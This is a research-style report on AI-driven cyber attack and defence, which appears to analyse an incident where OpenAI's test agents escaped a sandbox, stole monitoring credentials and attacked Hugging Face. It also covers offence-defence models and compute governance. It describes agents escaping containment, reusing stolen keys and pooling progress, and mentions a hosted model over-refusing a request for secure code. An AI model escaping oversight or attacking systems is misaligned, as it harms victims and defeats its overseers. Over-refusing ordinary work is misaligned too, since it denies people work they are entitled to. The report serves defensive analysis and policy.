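Both investigations used compute to read more evidence in less time. Other defensive work can also scale with compute, up to the point where someone has to approve a change or accept its consequences.

| Task | What more compute adds | What still waits for people |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing logs | More events read, at any hour | Checking the important findings and acting on them |
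| Finding flaws | More code examined and more test attacks | Confirming the flaw and reporting it to the vendor |
| Fixing flaws | More draft patches and more tests of each | Approving the patch and installing it |
| Testing one's own systems | A new test after every change | Deciding which results justify repairs |
| Monitoring AI agents | More of their reasoning and actions checked | Deciding to stop the work, unless a rule already does |
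| Shutting down services | Faster search for affected machines | Weighing the harm to customers |

Responders can also use attacking agents to test their own systems. OpenAI closed one route through its package store on 5 and 6 July, but agents reached the internet by another route less than two days after the rebuilt store came online. Similar agents might have found the second route in time if OpenAI had first had them attack the rebuilt store in a closed environment. OpenAI now plans to run such tests regularly with its own models, although its existing security teams are still running the first ones.

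The defender's agents have some advantages in these tests. They can start with the source code, the network plan and an administrator's account. Nobody locks them out when an attempt fails, so they can use a large token budget without the risk that limits an attacker's retries. However, the test environment has to be secure, since the July attack began as a test of hacking ability.

After finding a flaw, responders still have to repair it. OpenAI reported the package store's flaws to JFrog, the company that makes the software, and the two companies together reproduced the flaws and checked the patches. Other organisations that run the software still face the usual delay in installing those patches. Where staff already have a backlog of patches, more compute for testing would lengthen it unless the extra agents also help staff choose and check repairs.

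Whether to shut down a system depends on who would suffer. On 20 July, OpenAI blocked outgoing network access for its research sandboxes and eventually removed the package store from them, which mostly disrupted its own research. Hugging Face runs a public platform, so switching off its data processing would affect customers who had nothing to do with the attack. An AI agent can estimate how many customers would be affected, but a manager still has to choose between interrupting their work and leaving the intruder inside, or approve a rule for that choice beforehand.

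Companies could let AI make more of these changes without waiting for approval, but an agent that can isolate any machine or cancel any account needs powerful credentials, which an intruder could steal and use against the company. The agents' theft of OpenAI's monitoring credentials shows that this is a practical concern. Giving the defending agent access to only one part of the network at a time would limit the damage, but it would also slow the response to an attack that crosses several parts.

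### Vetted access or a model of one's own

Refusals were already a problem for security workers before the July attack. In June, the security researcher Matt Suiche complained to TechCrunch that Anthropic's Fable treated a request to "write secure code" as cybersecurity work. The service then passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8 (The Context, 2026). Suiche thought the filter was reacting to keywords. Wijk and colleagues also ran into OpenAI's cyber safeguards early in their investigation, even though they were working in OpenAI's offices.

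Relaxing the safeguards for everyone would also help attackers. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. If a responder's request looks the same as an attacker's, the provider needs to know something about the sender to tell the two apart.

Under vetted access, the provider checks who a defender is and then lifts some restrictions. OpenAI's Daybreak programme is meant to give approved defenders stronger models. The METR and Redwood investigation shows how much such access can offer. OpenAI switched off the cyber safeguards for the investigators, gave them a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol and raised their usage limit tenfold. A vetted defender gets a leading model without buying chips, and the provider can monitor use and withdraw access after abuse.

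But the investigators had negotiated their access with OpenAI, and its staff were available to remove obstacles. A company that discovers an attack on a Saturday night can't wait for an application to go through, so it needs approval in advance. Small organisations may find it hardest to prove that they are qualified. Vetted accounts would also be worth stealing, because they would give an attacker a leading model with fewer restrictions.

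Hugging Face recommends that responders test a capable model on their own hardware and have it ready before an incident. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also advises security teams to plan for refusals by hosted models. When a model runs locally, no provider can refuse a request or suspend the account during an attack, and the evidence stays with the victim. If Hugging Face had sent its logs to OpenAI's models, it would have given OpenAI live credentials without knowing that OpenAI's agents were attacking it.

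Attackers can use the same open models, with no provider monitoring them. This is a serious argument against releasing more capable models, but a weaker one against defenders using those already public, since Hugging Face gave attackers nothing new by running GLM-5.2. Defenders who run open models also have to pay for hardware and staff, and the models are months behind the best closed ones.

That lag matters less for decoding an attack than for finding unknown flaws before a leading model does. GLM-5.2 could decode most of the commands written by agents that probably used a stronger model, because reading an attack is often easier than inventing one. Vetted access is worth more for finding flaws. A company that can afford both could use the hosted model to test its software routinely and keep the local one ready for an intrusion. A clinic without a server or a security team would have to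 buy this help from a security company, preferably under a contract that already covers nights and weekends.

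## Whether more resources on both sides favour attack or defence

Giving both sides more compute can help attackers at one level of spending and defenders at another. The offence-defence balance compares what attackers must spend to succeed with what defenders must spend to stop them. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how this balance changes as both sides' budgets grow.

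Some older definitions treat the balance as a fixed ratio, so that if $3 million of attack just beats $1 million of defence, $6 million just beats $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a border wall to show why this can be wrong. Attackers can go around a wall that covers half the border. Doubling the budget closes the gap, which makes the wall far more than twice as useful.

### Two searches for the same flaws

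Their model of cyber attack concerns zero-days, flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. A program has a fixed number of flaws, and both sides search it at random. One unit of effort finds one flaw on average until none are left. The attacker can use only what the defender has missed:

attacker's private flaws = flaws the attacker finds × share of all flaws the defender has missed

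The table applies this to a program with 100 flaws.

| Defender's effort | Private flaws if the attacker's effort is equal | Private flaws if the attacker's effort is ten times as great |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 48 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 |
| 25 | 19 | 75 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 75 | 19 | 25 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

When both sides search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, so more effort on both sides gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. Once each side has put in more than 50 units of effort, the defender already knows about a growing share of the flaws the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling and find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. An attacker with ten times the defender's effort does much better at first, but it has found all 100 flaws by the time the defender has found ten, and more chips then add nothing to its search.

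In a real search, the remaining flaws get harder to find as the easy ones disappear. If 100 units of effort find 63% of the flaws, 200 find 86% and 300 find 95%, the attacker's private stock of flaws still peaks at 25, but it only falls to about five when each side spends 300 units. Getting the stock below one takes about 460 units each, and a single good flaw can be enough for a break-in. Garfinkel and Dafoe also report that diminishing returns don't change the basic pattern. However, diminishing returns mean that both sides must put in much more effort before the balance favours defence.

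The model also assumes that the two searches are independent. If each side independently finds ten of the 100 flaws, the attacker finds an average of nine that the defender misses. If 80% of the attacker's discoveries match the defender's, that number falls to two. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite evidence that attackers and defenders rarely find the same flaws, though they do not consider it conclusive. Ozment, who dated eight years of flaws in the OpenBSD operating system, found that some types of discovery are not independent.

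AI could increase the overlap between what attackers and defenders find, because two copies of one model reading the same code will probably notice similar things. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a 2026 forum post, expects this to help defenders. But it adds that attackers already avoid overlap with fuzzing by concentrating on code that nobody has fuzzed. (Fuzzing is an older method that feeds programs unusual inputs to make them fail.) An attacker could similarly use a different model from the defender's or look where the defender's model does poorly.

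### When the defensive phase doesn't arrive

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce the pattern. First, fully defending any one point must stop attacks there. Second, the defender must be able to cover every point with enough investment. Third, the attacker must be able to find a gap when investment is lower. Fourth, the attacker's overall success must depend on breaking through at one or more points.

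New code can prevent the defender from finding every flaw. If developers add 20 flaws a month and the defender finds half of all open flaws each month, the number left after each search settles at 20. If the defender finds 90%, it settles at about two. The attacker therefore always has flaws to look for, even if the defender's budget keeps growing in line with the amount of code. Murphy and Stone point out that new features, suppliers' changes and even security fixes can add flaws. Searching code before release would help most, because flaws found then never reach a customer.

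When patching is slow, attackers can still exploit a flaw after it is found, and the published patch shows them where it is. If vendors release 100 relevant patches a month and a company takes 43 days to install each one, its network has about 140 known, unpatched flaws at any time. If AI doubles the number of patches and the company still takes 43 days, it has about 280. Better searching by vendors can therefore make a slow customer easier to attack, at least until fewer old flaws remain to be found. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* argues that AI changes the defender's position only if the defender can process the findings and release fixes.

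The forum post optimistically estimates that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and methods, probably found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. The argument is that nobody had searched most of this code before and that severe flaws are often simple to spot, with exceptions such as errors that depend on the exact timing of two operations. On this view, no later model will find as many old flaws as Mythos Preview did. This is one writer's estimate and covers only reviewed code, but if it is right, that code is well into the phase that favours defence.

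The post still expects 2026 and 2027 to be rough because patching is slow. In 2025, vendors and researchers published around 4,000 flaws rated critical, while the US government added about 240 to its list of flaws that attackers were using. The post attributes most of this 17-fold difference to attackers' lack of time. If so, AI that writes working attacks could make many more known flaws dangerous without finding new ones.

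Some conflicts may never reach a defensive phase. Garfinkel and Dafoe's example is missile defence, where some interceptors miss however many the defender fires:

hits = missiles × (chance that an interceptor misses) ^ (interceptors per missile)

If ten missiles face 20 interceptors, two per missile, and each interceptor has a 30% chance of missing, an average of 0.9 missiles get through. With 100 missiles and 200 interceptors, nine do. These figures equal the number of targets hit only if every missile that gets through hits its target. Stopping live intrusions may be closer to missile defence than to the search for flaws. If the numbers of intruders and analysts both grow tenfold and each analyst misses as often as before, ten times as many intruders succeed. More investment would help defenders only if it reduced the miss rate or gave them more analysts per intruder.

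### Adding layers of defence

Defenders can also make each intrusion depend on beating several defences. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, models a "blockade" in which every attempt has to pass all of them. If each of *k* independent defences lets one attempt in ten through:

success per attempt = 0.1ᵏ

chance of at least one success in *N* attempts = 1 − (1 − 0.1ᵏ)ᴺ

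If each layer of defence independently lets through one attempt in ten, three layers let through one in 1,000 and six let through one in a million. When success is rare, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts gets through *k* layers is roughly *N* × 0.1ᵏ. An attacker would therefore have to make ten times as many attempts, and buy ten times the chips, to offset one extra layer.

In this model, weak defences can combine to give strong protection. In one of Lohn's examples, ten defences that each fail 43% of the time hold the chance of a breach to 0.1% against five attempts. Matching that protection against a million attempts takes 25 such defences. The number of defences needed grows far more slowly than the number of attempts, but each defence costs money and may slow people's work, and a small company could struggle to run even ten.

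The formula counts extra compute only as more attempts. Longer attempts can also raise the chance of passing each layer, as they did for whole tasks in AISI's tests. If two doublings of the tokens per attempt raised that chance from 10% to 20%, each attempt would use four times the tokens but be 64 times as likely to pass all six layers (2⁶). Using the same tokens for four times as many short attempts would make success only about four times as likely. Nobody has tested whether AISI's log-linear rule applies to separate layers.

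### Attackers that keep their progress

In the blockade, an attacker who fails at any layer has to start again from the first, but a real intruder can often reuse a stolen password. If each layer stays open once beaten, the attacker needs an average of ten tries per layer, rather than having to beat every layer in a single attempt.

| Layers | Average attempts if each starts from the beginning | Average tries if the attacker keeps its progress |
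|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 20 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 30 |
| 6 | 1 million | 60 |
| 7 | 10 million | 70 |

The attacker now needs 60 tries to get through six layers, instead of a million. Lohn's formula for this case gives 54 because it counts only the failures. Compute is hardly an obstacle at that scale, and the layers protect the network mainly by giving responders more chances to notice the attack.

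Lohn therefore adds a chance of detection at each failed attempt. If that chance is 5%, an attacker running one campaign gets through six layers unnoticed about 6% of the time (0.95⁵⁴). If it is 1%, the attacker succeeds 58% of the time. With 100 separate campaigns and 5% detection, at least one almost certainly succeeds. To reduce that risk below 5%, the defender would need 17 layers, or six layers with detection of about 13% per attempt. Better detection is probably more realistic for a team that can't add 11 more layers.

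The calculation assumes that attackers don't share what they have learned, because defenders might be listening. That assumption poorly describes copies of one AI system, such as the agents that pooled their findings in the Hugging Face attack. If 100 copies pool their progress, they need the 60 tries in total, fewer than one each, and if defenders catch one copy, the others keep the shared progress.

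Much then depends on how fully responders can repair their defences. Lohn assumes that responders who detect an attacker learn from their logs which defences it has broken and restore all of them. OpenAI's responders failed to do this in July, when they missed saved keys that let agents back in. But Lohn's model also leaves out a benefit to defenders, who can lock out every copy that relies on a stolen password by changing it. Responders who can find all the affected credentials would do better against a group that shares its methods than against one whose members have each found their own way in.

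### Speed and shared weaknesses

Lohn's "delay" model assumes that every defence eventually fails but holds the attacker up while responders look for it. The chance of getting through unnoticed is:

e^(−detections per hour × hours per layer × number of layers)

If responders detect an intruder at an average rate of once an hour and an attacker needs an hour to get through each of six layers of defence, an attack succeeds 0.25% of the time. If both sides become ten times as fast, the success rate stays the same, but attackers can make ten times as many attempts in a day. Adding two or three more layers offsets the extra attempts. Lohn concludes that small additions to a defence can compensate for enormous increases in speed.

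That conclusion depends on detection speeding up by the same factor. If only the attacker becomes ten times as fast, its chance of success rises from 0.25% to 55%, and the defender would need 60 layers to bring it back down. Responders with only conventional tools are closer to this case than to one in which both sides speed up. Lohn says the results are more sensitive to a change in relative speed, but doubts that AI will speed up every part of an attack, because phishing still depends on people responding and file transfers are still limited by bandwidth. Defenders can also slow an intruder, for example by limiting transfers or requiring approval before anyone deletes a backup.

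Layers that share a weakness are a problem at any speed. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 finds an administrator's password that can be used to switch off every defence. Adding layers can't reduce the chance of success per attempt below 0.1%, so a network with six layers is hardly safer than one with four. Such weaknesses are common because one account system often controls the firewall, the monitoring software and the backups. Kutscher's advice to keep backups outside that system may do more good than adding another security product.

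Using the average strength of several layers of defence underestimates their combined protection when the layers vary in strength but are independent. Lohn calculates that an attacker fails 98 times on average before getting through two layers that each let 2% of attempts through, but 131 times when one lets through 1% and the other 3%. Assuming that layers are independent when they are not overestimates the protection, and that error can be many times larger.

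### When one side has more compute

An attacker can concentrate its hardware on one target, while each defender mostly relies on its own hardware. Suppose an attacker has 500 H100s, and 100 companies that use the same program have ten each. Together the companies have twice as much hardware as the attacker, but the attacker has 50 times as much as any one of them.

If ten H100s can find one of the program's 100 flaws in a month, the attacker finds 50, and a company that searches alone leaves nearly all of those usable. If the 100 companies search independently and share their results, they find about 63 different flaws, leaving the attacker with about 18 that they missed. If they divide the code so that nobody repeats work, they can find all 100. Sharing helps each company as much as buying a huge number of chips would, provided that every company installs the fixes.

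In a second 2025 paper, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn describes this reuse as an advantage that defenders gain from their greater numbers. A defender can pass on the signature of a new attack automatically, whereas attackers who share a technique risk exposing it. CSET, the Georgetown University centre where Lohn works, argues that sharing information about phishing may become even more useful if campaigns reach more organisations. But a fix for common software doesn't help a company whose own settings are wrong, and hardware flaws can be hard to patch.

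Lohn also says that defenders can see their own networks and put powerful computers beside them. A defender can easily scan a gigabyte of its own software, while an intruder would risk detection by scanning it on the victim's machine or sending it elsewhere. This advantage disappears for open-source code, which anyone can study on their own hardware. Owners also don't always know their networks well. Rob Joyce, then head of the US National Security Agency's hacking unit, said in 2016 that his team put in the time to know a target's network better than the people who designed and secured it.

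Even a large lead in compute may not be enough for the defender, because the result depends more on how much the two sides' findings overlap than on how many each side has. Lohn imagines a defending AI that finds and blocks a million possible methods of attack while a weaker attacking AI finds only a thousand. The attacker needs just one method that the defender missed. If the defender has a 99.9% chance of having found each of the attacker's methods, independently of the others, the attacker still has about a 63% chance of having one that works (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If the defender finds everything the attacker does, that chance is zero.

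Attackers have often concentrated on the most valuable targets because skilled people were scarce, a limit that Irregular's *Offense at Scale* calls "attacker scarcity". An attacker with enough chips to run thousands of copies of a skilled AI system could also pursue small companies. The attacker might then use less compute against each small company than against a bank, but far more than small companies face today.

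### What broader assessments expect

Lohn's second paper collects nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, then considers how AI would change each. It concludes that no single answer covers the whole field. By its analysis, if expert-level AI became widely available, small organisations could configure their systems as well as large companies do, and might even become harder targets because they have fewer machines to protect. Lohn also suggests that defenders have more to gain from speed, since attackers are already fast and much of the delay is in installing fixes.

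Other factors favour attack. Defenders need systems that keep working, while attackers can put up with a tool that often fails. Attackers may also be able to deceive the defender's AI, and Lohn notes that more advanced models have historically been harder to secure.

According to the 2026 analysis that estimated the hardware needs of highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, attackers are likely to gain first, perhaps dramatically against poorly funded organisations. This is because attackers can tolerate unreliable tools, while defenders must pay to run AI across everything they protect. The analysis suggests that AI could favour defenders in the long run, but regional utilities and hospitals may be slow to benefit. The harm during the transition would depend on how far defenders in each sector lag behind attackers in adopting AI.

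The growing backlog of patches in 2025 supports the forecast of an early advantage for attackers. There is less evidence for a later defensive advantage. It consists mainly of models like Garfinkel and Dafoe's and early success in finding old flaws. This evidence applies better to software vendors than to the organisations that have to install the fixes.

### What an estimate of the gap needs

Calculating how far an AI system with a given stock of chips could outpace a given response team would require at least the following quantities.

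| Quantity | Best evidence available | How well measured |
|---|---|---|
| Compute on each side | Chip and server benchmarks | Good for a known machine, poor for attackers' total hardware |
| Success per attempt | AISI's simulated networks | Good, but without people defending |
| Cost per attempt | $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy | Good for that test |
| Detection per attempt | Irregular's evasion tests | Poor, with no result against a human team |
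| Progress kept after a failure | Incident reports such as OpenAI's | No general figure |
| Independence of attempts and defences | Individual cases | No general figure |
| Time to detect an intruder | Medians of 3 days (Sophos) and 14 (Mandiant) | Good for human intruders |
| Time to install a patch | Median of 43 days (Verizon) | Good for flaws already in use |
| Remaining flaws, and new ones per month | One estimate that 70–80% are found in reviewed code | Poor |
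| Overlap between the two sides' discoveries | Studies from before current AI models | Poor |

Cost estimates are more precise for simulated networks than for real operations. Lohn notes that published estimates of the cost of an offensive cyber operation differ by a factor of a million. Part of that range may reflect different kinds of operation, but the estimates give little basis for predicting how many attackers would find a particular target worthwhile.

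Lohn's largest worked example, with 100,000 attackers and 15 defences, shows which errors matter most. Each defence lets 5% of attempts through, and each failed attempt has a 5% chance of detection. The table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Chance of at least one breach |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| Ten times as many attackers | 36% |
| Detection per attempt of 2.5% instead of 5% | Over 99% |
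| Ten independent defences instead of 15 | Over 99% |
| Each defence lets through 10% instead of 5% | Over 99% |
| Detection per attempt of 10% instead of 5% | About one in 100 million |

The risk is proportional to the number of attackers but depends exponentially on detection and on the number and strength of the defences, so a tenfold error in the number of attackers matters less than a twofold error in detection. Nobody can currently measure detection of AI agents to within a factor of two, so the 4% figure is unreliable.

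Better counts of the world's chips would therefore do little to narrow the estimate. It would be more useful to test agents with several token budgets against a monitored network and a human team with conventional tools. The test would measure how often attempts trigger a response, how quickly the team acts, and how much of its progress the agent can still use on the next attempt. Repeating the test with AI-equipped responders would show how much their own compute changes the results.

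## Limiting access to compute in advance

Governments can try to limit an attacker's hardware before an attack begins. Compute governance covers the rules and technical measures that control who can obtain or use AI hardware, and for what. Governments wrote most of the existing rules to slow rival countries' AI development or to monitor very large training runs. An autonomous system running on two rented servers is far too small to fall under most of these rules.

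### Six measures and how ready they are

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 measures by technical readiness. Some work today, some need only engineering, some need research and have no working prototype, and some are speculative. The ratings are one researcher's judgement of published work, so secret or commercial projects may be further along. The table groups the most discussed measures into six kinds.

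| Measure | What it observes | What it can block | Hardware it reaches | Readiness | Legal status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Declared buyers and destinations | New shipments to listed countries | Data-centre chips before delivery | Works today | In force in the US, stricter bills pending |
| Chip registry | Serial numbers and declared owners | Nothing directly, but it exposes missing chips | Data-centre chips sold after it starts | Needs engineering | Mostly proposals |
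| Location checks | How far a chip is from known servers | Smuggling, if a failed check disables the chip | Data-centre chips with suitable software | Needs engineering | In a US bill that has not passed |
| KYC for cloud rental | The customer's identity and owners | New accounts | Rented cloud | Needs engineering | In force in the US for large rentals linked to listed countries |
| Training thresholds | Operations that the developer reports | Large new models, if the law requires approval | Developers' clusters | Reporting works today | In force in the EU, revoked in the US |
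| Usage limits in chips | Operations performed, or a licence's expiry date | Any use without a valid licence | Future chips | Needs research | Proposals only |

None of these measures covers computers that people already have at home. The measures that work today rely mostly on paperwork, in which companies report what they sell or train and a regulator can then refuse permission. Ansari finds that the measures a treaty between rival states would need most, such as a secure count of each chip's operations, are among the least developed.

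### Export controls and rented chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but it keeps changing how strict the restrictions are. In January 2026, the Trump administration planned to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 in return for a 25% payment to the government, and the White House's AI adviser opposed a bill requiring more export licences, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). By early December, Nvidia had stopped these sales and congressional leaders had agreed to add three stricter bills to the annual defence act, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

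The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act would require companies to track exported chips. None of the three bills had become law.

Until November, Chinese companies could often rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy. The Commerce Department had advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the customer receives no hardware, software or technology (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). A rule in force since 19 November requires suppliers to get a licence before supplying advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will give a company based in China or another listed country more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A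 chip's total processing performance is its arithmetic rate multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores 15,824, so the threshold equals about 758 H100s.

The rule also works as a know-your-customer check, because suppliers have to ask whether a foreign data centre's customers belong to companies in the listed countries. If the data centre won't provide the information, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers chips used to train or supply models for such companies. Data centres that already serve them above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. WilmerHale questions whether the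 Commerce Department has the legal authority for the rule, since the department had earlier supported a bill to grant it that authority.

An autonomous system would rarely trigger the rule. 758 H100s could run between 1,900 and 9,500 copies of a model like Kimi K2.6, at 20 to 100 copies per eight-chip server. A system using a Canadian shop's stolen account would also pass a check that looks for Chinese owners, though the records might help a provider find the account later. A 2023 US executive order set a wider requirement, telling cloud companies to verify all foreign customers, but a later order revoked it in January 2025. Even a wider check can miss a customer who divides work among several providers, because none of them sees all of it.

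The November rule also abolished an export category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The category dated from January 2025, and the government had never enforced it.

Smuggling weakens all of these controls. A US senator's office cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, $100 million buys 3,200 H100s, enough to run 8,000 to 40,000 copies of Kimi K2.6. In May 2026, the Senate passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting fines, but it still needed House approval.

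### Tracking chips after the sale

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a coded message from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 4 milliseconds is at most 600 km from the server. Its owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away but can't make it seem closer. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

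In March 2026, the US chip industry's association called the chip tracking in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him the company could do the tracking. Nvidia did not confirm this to reporters, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). But on 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can report where its chips are.

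The bill may not lead to automatic checks on every chip, because companies could also comply through inspections or written declarations. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과* (2026) reports that the version a House committee approved in March required neither location-tracking technology nor a remote off-switch, and accepted some existing business practices instead. Eastland describes the December version as requiring either location tracking or "inventory monitoring".

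A registry would record each chip's owner from the factory onwards. This is practical for new chips because fewer than two dozen factories could make the most advanced types in 2023. It is much harder for the millions of chips already sold. Some countries are starting to collect part of this information. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

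Even perfect tracking shows only where a chip is. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they were running on chips that were where they should have been, in OpenAI's own data centres.

### Limits on training and a global pause

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A thousand H100 chips working at 40% of their rated speed would take nearly ten months to do that much training. A 2023 US executive order also set a reporting threshold, but it has since been revoked. Neither the EU nor the US set up an independent way to check the figures that developers report.

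*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much stricter limit, a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop anyone in the world from training a model above a set threshold. The plan combines limits built into chips, records of who owns and uses the chips, and legal controls on production and export. The paper compares this to income tax, in which the law sets the rate, employers withhold the money in advance and auditors look for evasion afterwards. An expert panel would lower the threshold as training became more efficient. The paper does not claim that the technology or the political will already exists.

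In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt progress towards AI that far exceeds human ability. Their draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and further training of existing models above 10²³. Training runs above 10²² would require approval and monitoring. They say the thresholds are guesses and that governments are not yet willing to sign.

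Developers have several ways around a threshold. They can train a large model, never release it and use its answers to train a smaller one that stays below the limit. They can also adapt an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to train it. Or they can split a run into smaller jobs. In one analysis that Ansari cites, a developer could theoretically disguise the 5.8 × 10²³ operations used to train the language model BLOOM as 58 separate jobs of 10²² each. Companies have also trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, which is harder to spot than training in a single large data centre.

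### How much delay a limit buys

Suppose a law limits everyone to a hundredth of the compute that a dangerous capability needs today. Better methods reduce that need every year, so the capability eventually fits under the limit. If R is the cut in available compute and g is the yearly gain in efficiency, the limit stops working when gᵗ = R, where t is the number of years. Solving for t gives:

years of delay = ln(R) ÷ ln(g)

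| Cut in available compute | Gain of 3 times a year | Gain of 6 times a year | Gain of 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 1.0 year |
| 100-fold | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 1,000-fold | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 3.0 years |

Every further tenfold cut adds the same delay, although it takes away far more of what legitimate users have left. The formula holds only if everyone obeys the limit and efficiency improves steadily. A single invention can cancel much of the delay at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the operations needed for training by an estimated 7.2 times, which would cancel 1.8 years of delay if efficiency improves 3 times per year.

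But a limit could also slow the research behind these gains, because experiments need chips too. If the yearly gain fell from 3 times to 1.5 times, it would take more than 11 years, instead of about four, to cancel out a hundredfold cut in compute. Scher and colleagues' treaty would therefore ban much of that research as well as restrict hardware, even though they call research bans a bad idea in normal circumstances.

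Estimates of g differ mainly because they measure different things.

| Estimate | What becomes cheaper | Yearly gain | Delay from a 100-fold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used by Scher and colleagues | Operations to train a model of a given ability | 3 times | 4.2 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, better methods only | Operations to reach a given test score with a trained model | About 3 times | 4.2 years |
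| Gundlach and colleagues, full price | Money to reach a given test score | 5 to 10 times | 2.0 to 2.9 years |
| Epoch AI | Money for a given level of performance | 9 to 900 times | 0.7 to 2.1 years |

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected the prices of running models on science, mathematics and programming tests between April 2024 and late 2025. To isolate the effect of better methods, they looked only at open-weight models, where competition keeps profits low, and then adjusted for falling hardware prices. They estimate a slower fall in prices than Epoch AI does, partly because they count the extra tokens that newer models use. Prices fell by a factor of 31 a year at the highest scores but only 1.7 at the lowest. For programming, they had too little data to rule out zero progress.

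Which estimate to use depends on the kind of limit. If the number of chips is capped, an attacker can gain only from better methods, by a factor of about 3 a year. An attacker limited by money also gains from cheaper chips and price competition, so the 5-to-10-times range is a better guide.

Progress in cyber attacks may be faster than in these tests. Less than three months after GPT-6 Astra's release, GPT-6.2 Astra had cut the typical cost of a run on AISI's Zero Energy network by about 60%. At that pace, the cost would fall about 40-fold in a year, and the savings would offset a hundredfold cut in compute after only 15 months. This is weak evidence for a trend, however, because it comes from two models from one company, which sets their prices.

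### A model that already exists

Training efficiency and inference efficiency can have different effects even if they improve at similar rates. Training efficiency determines how soon someone can make a model of a given ability under a compute limit. Inference efficiency determines how much work a finished model can do on given hardware. A developer can also improve one by reducing the other, for example by using more compute to train a small model so that it needs less compute to run.

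A limit on training does not delay the use of models whose weights are already public. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is five times the maximum in MIRI's draft treaty but below the EU threshold. The treaty would prohibit training such a model again, but anyone with a copy could still run it on a laptop with 128 GB of memory.

Existing models can also improve without another large training run. Better software lets the same chips run more copies, and a better harness or a larger token budget can help each copy succeed more often. However, some inference gains come from new, smaller models, which a training limit would delay.

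Cutting the hardware available for running a model works immediately, but it usually reduces the number of copies rather than their ability. An attacker who is cut from 1,000 H100s to eight can run about 100 copies of Kimi K2.6 instead of 12,500, and each is as capable as before. With six H100s, the attacker can't load the model at 4 bits and has to use a weaker one. The delay formula assumes that ability changes smoothly with hardware, so it fits inference much less well than training.

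Customer checks, account suspensions and emergency shutdowns can act on a running model. Location checks could too, if a failed check disabled the chip. Ansari notes that researchers have produced almost nothing specifically for governing inference. One difficulty is that an intruder's agent and a customer's coding assistant can use a chip in much the same way. Software that monitors power use and network traffic has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy when customers were not trying to hide it, but this does not help a provider tell legitimate inference from harmful inference.

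### Limits built into chips

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that checks everything going in and out. If someone tries to open the enclosure, it erases the secret keys and can permanently disable the chip. The second processor could prove a claim, such as "this model took less than a certain amount of training", without revealing the model. It could also enforce rules on what the chip may do.

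Some of these rules, unlike a training threshold, would apply to finished models. A developer could encrypt a model's weights so that only approved chips could run them, and a thief who copied the files could not use them. Chips could also be designed not to work outside an approved location or without a current licence. These measures would not restrict the use of models whose weights are already public, or of older chips without the enclosure.

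Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might stop working unless their owners install regular updates, for example every three months. An agent could use a hijacked chip for up to three months after the authorities decided to cut it off, long enough for a population of agents growing by 50% a month to more than triple. A shorter interval would stop the agent sooner, but a failure in the update system would also shut down hospitals and banks sooner.

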